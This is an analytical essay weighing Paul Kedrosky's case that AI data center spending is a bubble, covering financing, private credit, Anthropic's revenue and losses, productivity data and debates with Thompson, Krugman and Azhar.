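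Equipment delays cost money because interest starts before rent does. If the SPV in the example above borrowed its $6.6 billion at 6.5 percent, each year of waiting for a transformer would cost about $430 million in interest, and any chips already in the building would age. In a March article about lessons from Hitachi Energy, a transformer maker with an interest in the subject, Fortune (2026) reported that 92 percent of data center leaders called grid constraints the top factor slowing projects, and that 44 percent faced waits of more than four years for a utility connection. So this sign had appeared too, but it is ambiguous, because long queues can bankrupt a borrower while also slowing construction, which makes a glut less likely. If Kedrosky is right about duplicate orders, the queues are also shorter than they appear.

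In March, Kedrosky told Thompson how he expected the bust to unfold. A modest slowdown in demand, perhaps because cheaper chips took over inference, would lead buyers to cancel their extra orders. Nvidia's business would halve, as would happen if orders were twice real demand, and makers of transformers and air conditioning would fall with it. Owners of half-empty data centers would then dump tokens on the market at very low prices. He said they would charge enough to cover their fixed costs, but they could go lower, because a company that has already paid for its chips does better running them at any price above the cost of electricity and staff than leaving them idle. Cheap tokens would let employers replace office workers faster, so by his account the crash would speed up the job losses that people fear from AI's success.

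This had not happened by the autumn of 2026. Rents for old chips were still rising, and imports of AI equipment jumped in the third quarter. But companies brought in some of that equipment early to avoid a December tariff, and Kedrosky warned about buying ahead of need. A drop in orders in early 2027 would partly result from that rush and could easily be mistaken for the start of a crash.

### A dollar of spending, two dollars of value

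Kedrosky offered one measurable sign that the boom was turning. He told Thompson in March 2026 that two years earlier, a company that announced a dollar of AI capex gained about two dollars of market value. By about September 2025, it gained roughly one dollar or less. From October or November, he said, such announcements reduced a company's value, citing Oracle as an example.

Thompson asked why companies kept raising their budgets if shareholders punished them for it. Kedrosky answered that stopping would be worse. The first company to cut spending tells investors that it has given up on being one of the few survivors, so it loses that chance and its shares fall too. Spending can therefore keep rising after investors turn against it, which makes their disapproval a poor guide to when the boom will end.

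Share prices in early 2026 partly supported his view. Thompson reported that the S&P 500 rose about 0.5 percent in the first two months of the year while the seven largest technology stocks fell 5 percent. Microsoft was down 13 percent by the day of the interview. Kedrosky said Microsoft alone had probably taken eight to ten points or more off the index. Microsoft was about 6 percent of the index, so a 13 percent fall would lower the index by about 0.8 percent.

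However, all seven stocks were down, including Apple, which spends far less on data centers than the others, so something besides capex was probably hurting them. Kedrosky also didn't explain how he separated the effect of a spending plan from the other news companies release the same day. And both men agreed that investors knew so little about AI's economic effects that a piece of science fiction, the Citrini essay, had moved the market by hundreds of billions of dollars. If so, investors' reaction to capex isn't very informative either.

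### Trouble arrives through software

Events matched his forecast most clearly in private credit, though the trouble came from an unexpected direction. Early in 2026, investors sold shares in companies that rent out business software, a selloff traders called the "SaaS-pocalypse" (SaaS is software as a service). Kedrosky told Thompson that the price of tokens had dropped by 70 to 90 percent a year, which made it easier to compete with these companies. A customer paying $10 million to $20 million a year can now threaten to leave, though Kedrosky doesn't expect every business to write its own version of Salesforce.

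Private credit funds had invested heavily in software companies between 2021 and 2023. As those holdings lost value, the funds' exposure to data centers also began to look too large, and their investors tried to withdraw their money. Kedrosky said Blue Owl had briefly stopped withdrawals and that Apollo or Blackstone, he wasn't sure which, was restricting them. Funds limit withdrawals because they can't quickly sell the loans they hold. Thompson (2026) called the situation "the growing private credit crisis" in his introduction to the written interview.

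Kedrosky treated this as confirmation and complained that investors who had dismissed his warning now called it obvious. He deserves some credit for having identified private credit as a weak spot. But by his own account the losses began in software, and he gave no example of a data center that had failed to pay its lenders. Software companies were in trouble because AI worked well enough to threaten them, which is not what one would expect if an AI bubble were bursting. He would answer that falling token prices hurt the sellers of AI as well. If prices fall 70 percent a year, they have to sell more than three times as many tokens each year to keep revenue level, and if prices fall 90 percent, ten times as many.

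### Neighbors and power bills

Kedrosky also expected public resistance. In the September 2025 interview he described a Northern Virginia exurb nearly surrounded by data centers, and told Thompson that we would "rapidly see an offshoring of data centers" to places such as India and the Middle East. By December he was linking the backlash to electricity bills. He told Krugman that utilities like data centers because they are large, steady customers with good credit, and then raise everyone's rates to pay for the connections. Krugman pointed to the governor-elect of New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill, who had just won after promising to freeze rates.

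He was right that the opposition would become political, but it is less clear whether he was right about offshoring. Google announced a $15 billion data center project in India in October 2025 and Microsoft a $17.5 billion plan there in December, but total spending was growing so fast that these could be additions to American projects rather than replacements for them. In March 2026 Kedrosky said developers were instead staying in the United States and building their own natural gas plants, partly to avoid the anger over bills and partly because utilities couldn't keep up. He had told Krugman that such plants take four or five years, so in the meantime many data centers connect to the grid and promise to become self-sufficient later.

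These plants last for decades, so the boom could also leave behind plants that nobody needs. Kedrosky attributes 60 to 70 percent of recent earnings growth in the energy industry to data centers. Yet when Thompson asked who would win after the crash, Kedrosky named companies with heavy assets that don't go out of date, including makers of grid equipment. Minutes earlier, he had listed transformer suppliers among the losers. Both could be true if these suppliers fall first and recover later, but an investor would need to know the timing.

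### What he says he got wrong

On 17 November 2026, Kedrosky wrote that events had largely matched his general expectations. He added that with four forces at work, "failure is over-specified", meaning that the boom could fail in many ways and people would probably be watching the wrong one. This may be true, but it makes his forecast hard to test. He can count trouble in credit, property, technology or politics as the failure he predicted, and he has set no deadline for it.

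He admitted to one surprise, "how intertwined this would become with government" and how fragile that would make the boom. Government had always been one of his four forces, but in the conversation with Krugman he described it mainly as pushing companies to build faster. He now sees the connection as a weakness.

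## What have interviewers and other guests said against him?

Kedrosky met little resistance from his hosts in 2025. Thompson said in March 2026 that the September interview had "utterly convinced" him, and that he drove people crazy by talking about it so often. He was already sympathetic, and had pointed out in his introduction to that episode that the companies were nowhere near earning $400 billion from AI. On *Odd Lots*, co-host Tracy Alloway raised a question more than an objection when she suggested that such heavy spending could turn out to be either a moat or a weakness.

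Krugman began by saying that AI left him "completely at sea", and he mostly asked Kedrosky for explanations. When Kedrosky gave his figures for chip failures, Krugman said "Wow" and restated the point without asking where the figures came from. He was tougher on the other side of the debate in *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (2026), where he asked how AI companies could make up 40 percent of the stock market when AI revenue was about half a percent of GDP.

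The flat rejections came from people who weren't interviewing him. OPB's *Here’s why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* (2025) quotes both Kedrosky and the investor Ben Horowitz, who called the idea of a demand problem in five years "quite absurd". Mary Callahan Erdoes of JPMorgan Chase called talk of a bubble "a crazy concept". Neither remark comes with a figure, and Horowitz's firm, a16z, invests in AI.

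### Azhar's five gauges

Azeem Azhar, an investor who writes the newsletter *Exponential View*, made a more careful case. Thompson was uneasy that so many people had come to agree with Kedrosky, so he invited Azhar on to *Plain English* in October 2025, less than a month after Kedrosky's appearance. In the description of that episode, *Everybody Thinks AI Is a Bubble. What If They’re Wrong?*, Thompson (2025) wondered whether there was "a bubble of people calling AI a bubble".

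Azhar defines a bubble as a period of fast-rising prices and investment in which valuations drift far from what the assets can realistically earn. In a boom, earnings eventually catch up. He uses five gauges to tell them apart. Nolan (2025), in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs*, gave their readings in November 2025:

| Gauge | What it compares | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic strain | AI investment and the size of the economy | safe, but worsening |
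| Industry strain | AI revenue and AI investment | red |
| Revenue momentum | AI revenue now and earlier | safe, but worsening |
| Valuation heat | share prices and earnings | caution |
| Funding quality | the financing and safer ways of raising money | caution |

With one red gauge or none, Azhar calls it a boom. Two mean caution and three or more mean a bubble.

The red gauge measures essentially the problem Kedrosky describes. Nolan reports that AI revenue covered only about a sixth of the industry's investment, though the gauge turned red partly because Azhar had stopped counting forecast revenue. Kedrosky and Azhar agree that revenue is far too low for the spending but disagree about how much that proves. Kedrosky would call it a bubble if the builders can't repay their lenders, whatever the other four gauges read. Azhar's count can also signal trouble late, because financing often looks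 safe until revenue disappoints. But Azhar, unlike Kedrosky, has said in advance what would change his mind.

By June 2026 Azhar had better revenue data. He told Krugman that businesses and consumers were spending on AI at a rate of $150 billion a year at the end of May, and had spent about $90 billion over the previous twelve months. He counts each dollar once. If a customer pays OpenAI a dollar and OpenAI pays Microsoft 60 cents of it for servers, he records $1, whereas adding up the companies' sales would give $1.60.

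Azhar said that $150 billion in revenue roughly covers the depreciation on the past year's capex. Whether it does depends on how long the chips last. Suppose companies spend $700 billion in a year, 60 percent of it on chips and the rest on things that last 20 years. Those assets lose about $84 billion of value a year if the chips last six years, or $154 billion if they last three. The revenue easily covers the first figure and falls just short of the second, before electricity and staff are counted. A second year of the same spending doubles both figures. Azhar accepts this, and said that revenue would have to double "again and again".

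He also said funding quality had worsened over nine months and named Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, as companies with risky debt. He doesn't expect a repeat of 2008 because he thinks investors could trace the trouble to a single company. Kedrosky's account of SPVs and private credit suggests otherwise, as does the Bendheim Center's finding that risk is passing to investors who are hard to identify.

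### What changed Thompson's mind

By March 2026 Thompson had become Kedrosky's main challenger. He had believed in the bubble because of a theory he took from the economist Carlota Perez. In this theory, companies get excited about a new technology and spend faster than revenue can grow, then a crash follows, and then a golden age. If revenue keeps up with spending, the theory gives no reason to expect a crash.

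In late 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released new agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In January Thompson tried one of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, on the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their days. He asked how fathers' childcare time had changed over two decades, by the fathers' education and their children's ages. Five minutes later he had ten graphs. He couldn't tell whether they were right, so he sent them to an economist who does similar work. The economist's own results were almost identical and had taken several hours.

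One successful test shows that the tool is useful, which Kedrosky has never denied. Thompson's objection was about how much revenue the tool could bring in if everyone used it. Agents consume far more tokens than a chat does, and he imagined 100 million knowledge workers running them all day. At $7,000 a year each, that would bring in $700 billion, as much as companies were spending on AI. He had read of software engineers who used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens in a year, or even in a month.

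Revenue growth seemed to support him. Thompson wrote that Anthropic's revenue had doubled in two months and that OpenAI was reportedly adding $1 billion of annualized revenue a week. The payments company Stripe said AI companies were growing faster than any earlier generation of companies it had seen. Thompson lowered his estimate of the odds of a bubble from about 80 percent to 40 percent.

The Anthropic claim holds up, though it refers to the run rate (recent revenue scaled to a full year). The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* puts the run rate at $4 billion in July 2025 and over $9 billion by January 2026. In mid-February, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was on track for $14 billion over the next year. At the pace from January to mid-February, revenue doubles in roughly two months.

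But revenue can grow faster than spending and still fall further behind in dollars. In September 2025 Thompson compared AI revenue with about $400 billion of spending, and by March he was comparing it with $700 billion. That increase of about $300 billion was twice the annual revenue that Azhar counted in May. A few more doublings of revenue would close the gap, so the argument depends on how long revenue can keep doubling.

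### Coding and everything else

Kedrosky agreed that Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, were among the most important technologies to have emerged, but he didn't think anyone could extrapolate from programmers' use of them to other office work. An agent can check its own progress on a program, because the program either works or doesn't. The only test of a marketing slide may be whether the boss likes it. Coding is also "expansive", as he put it to Thompson, because new code needs tests and build routines, which are more code. Most office uses are "compressive", such as pulling the main points from a long report. Even bookkeeping, which has right answers, condenses data.

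Thompson found this compelling. In his written introduction, he described the revenue boom as a possible "sugar high", with explosive growth now and much slower growth once most software engineers have the tools.

Kedrosky had made a related argument to Krugman in December. He estimated that training accounts for 60 percent of the workload and consumers for 5 or 6 percent. That leaves about a third, and he said a huge part of it is coding. He thought one data center in northern Virginia could serve most of the consumers. He asked what would replace training if it shrinks, since not everyone on earth is going to write software.

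He named no source for these shares. Even if they are right, the drop in demand they imply is modest. If training fell by half, from 60 to 30 percent of today's workload, other work would have to grow by 75 percent to keep the same data centers busy. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent in a single quarter of 2026. Anthropic is only one company, and revenue doesn't measure workload, but with token prices falling, its workload may well have grown faster than its revenue. Finding enough work for the data centers still under construction is a harder problem.

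The point about compression is weaker than it sounds, because a model has to read a report before it can shorten it. A 300-page report might come to 150,000 tokens, and a customer who pays by the token pays for all of them, even if the answer is one paragraph. Agents also do a lot of work before giving a short answer. Azhar told Krugman that one of his agents sometimes works on a task for six or seven hours. To answer one question about the history of electrification, it set up a team of sub-agents with the personalities of well-known economists.

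Kedrosky's claim that agents suit programmers better than other people is better supported. Azhar, who disagrees with him about the bubble, says much the same. Azhar told Krugman that the tools obviously suit a programmer's workday but don't match the way he thinks through problems, and that his agent breaks every four or five days. He had also talked to executives at about 30 finance businesses in New York. All of them planned to spend more on AI next year, but none could point to an improvement of even a tenth of a percentage point from their spending so far. Companies can cut experimental budgets like these quickly.

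Thompson offered one more reply, on behalf of people more optimistic than he was. In Britain, cheaper coal led people to burn more of it, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Cheap tokens might likewise lead office workers to invent tasks that use far more of them. Thompson called this speculation and did not rest his case on it, but Kedrosky is also speculating when he assumes that office workers will keep asking mainly for summaries.

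### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's results for the following quarters partly support both sides. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from investor documents that Fortune (2026) described in August. Those for the third quarter come from Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| Quarter | Revenue | Same quarter of 2025 | Growth over previous quarter | Operating result |
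| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second, 2026 | over $11.5 billion | $787 million | about 144% | profit |
| Third, 2026 | $17 billion | $1.4 billion | about 47% | loss of $567 million |

Thompson was right that the surge was more than a blip. It lasted at least six months after Kedrosky's warning, though it may still have been a sugar high. Third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, nearly five times the February figure. Second-quarter revenue also beat the $10.9 billion that The Next Web said the company had expected.

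Kedrosky's argument would predict the slowdown, which shows up in dollars as well as percentages. Anthropic added about $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and about $5.5 billion in the third. But that is only one quarter, and the figures don't separate coding from other work. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have pulled back from Claude Code because of token costs. If that explains the slowdown, programmers want more than their employers will pay for, which is a different problem from running out of programmers to sell to.

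Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Companies sign such contracts when they need capacity quickly, so the loss is bad news for Anthropic but a good sign for data center owners. That explanation fits Azhar's remark to Krugman in June that demand for AI exceeded supply.

Kedrosky's strongest support is Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If revenue somehow kept growing by 47 percent every quarter, cumulative revenue would pass that amount in two years. The suppliers building for Anthropic therefore depend on continued growth at a company that has just lost money. The lenders Kedrosky describes took comfort from tenants as profitable as Meta and Google, and Anthropic is a much weaker tenant.

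### Where the productivity came from

Thompson and Kedrosky talked just after new figures showed American productivity growing at about 2.8 percent. Many people credited AI, but Kedrosky told Thompson that this was bad arithmetic. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, and data center spending raises output while barely changing hours, so productivity goes up even if nobody works any better.

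This repeats the mistake in his GDP calculation, because imported chips can't raise output per hour either. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the latest then available, AI investment added 0.14 points to growth after subtracting imports, according to the Axios figures. That is a twentieth of 2.8, and even the 0.73 points of early 2026 would explain only about a quarter of it. Building data centers also takes hours of work, which lowers the effect further.

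He may still be right that AI tools had little to do with it. Azhar told Krugman in June that he couldn't yet see AI in the productivity numbers, although the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the effect is already visible. Azhar expects a delay, citing the economic historian Paul David's finding that electricity raised productivity only after about half of American companies had adopted it. Factories first had to wear out their old equipment and reorganize their work. If AI takes nearly as long, the benefits could arrive well after the current chips have worn out.

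### The dead end

Kedrosky's claim about the technology itself has fared worst. He told Krugman in December 2025 that large language models were at an "architectural dead end" and were improving little outside software. He compared the public internet to Saudi Arabia's oil. AI companies had found a vast reserve of free text, had used most of it, and were now paying more for worse material. Software was the exception because a small mistake in code breaks the program, which teaches the model a lot. If someone changes a word in a sentence, readers may not agree on which version is better. (He calls this "gradient descent", but that is the name for the procedure that adjusts a model during training. He means that code gives a clearer signal.)

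In March Kedrosky used a composite of many tests from the research group Epoch AI to argue that AI progress was slowing. He estimated that models improved by more than 12 percent a year in 2022 and 2023, then by 5 to 6 percent, and most recently by 2 to 3 percent. Thompson objected that most of the measures he followed showed progress speeding up since the summer of 2025. One came from METR, a nonprofit that measures the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a person. Kedrosky called that measure "squishy" because it relies on estimates. He credited the recent gains to programs such as Claude Code that organize a model's work, which he compared to a nanny managing bratty kids.

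His percentages were a poor measure of improvement even then. A model that goes from 90 to 95 out of 100 on a test raises its score by less than 6 percent but makes half as many mistakes.

Events in 2026 refuted the claim. In June Azhar gave Krugman the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that would take a model a lot of resources, and in November AI proved it. The nanny doesn't explain such results well. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch counted solutions or progress on 372.

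The raw models also improved. They come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Kedrosky thought this stage had run out of material. METR (November 2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

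His explanation of why software was special holds up better than his forecast. A proof, like a program, is either correct or not, and METR's figures come from predicting OpenAI's own code. These results don't show whether models improved as much at marketing.

Part of Kedrosky's case for a bubble did rest on his claim that the models had hit a dead end. He argued that training would therefore have to decline, leaving data centers with too little work, and that companies would stop paying for models that were only 2 percent better. Now that training is producing better models again, companies have a reason to keep buying chips. Better models may also attract more customers outside software. His arguments about chips wearing out, careless lending and duplicate orders don't depend on the models stalling.

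Fast progress can make it harder to earn back the investment, because each new model makes the last one obsolete. Azhar raised this with Krugman, asking what would have to be true for that pattern to last if every model costs ten times as much as the one before and competitors overtake it within a couple of years. He said Chinese companies were building models nearly as good with much less capital, and called the question "really tricky".
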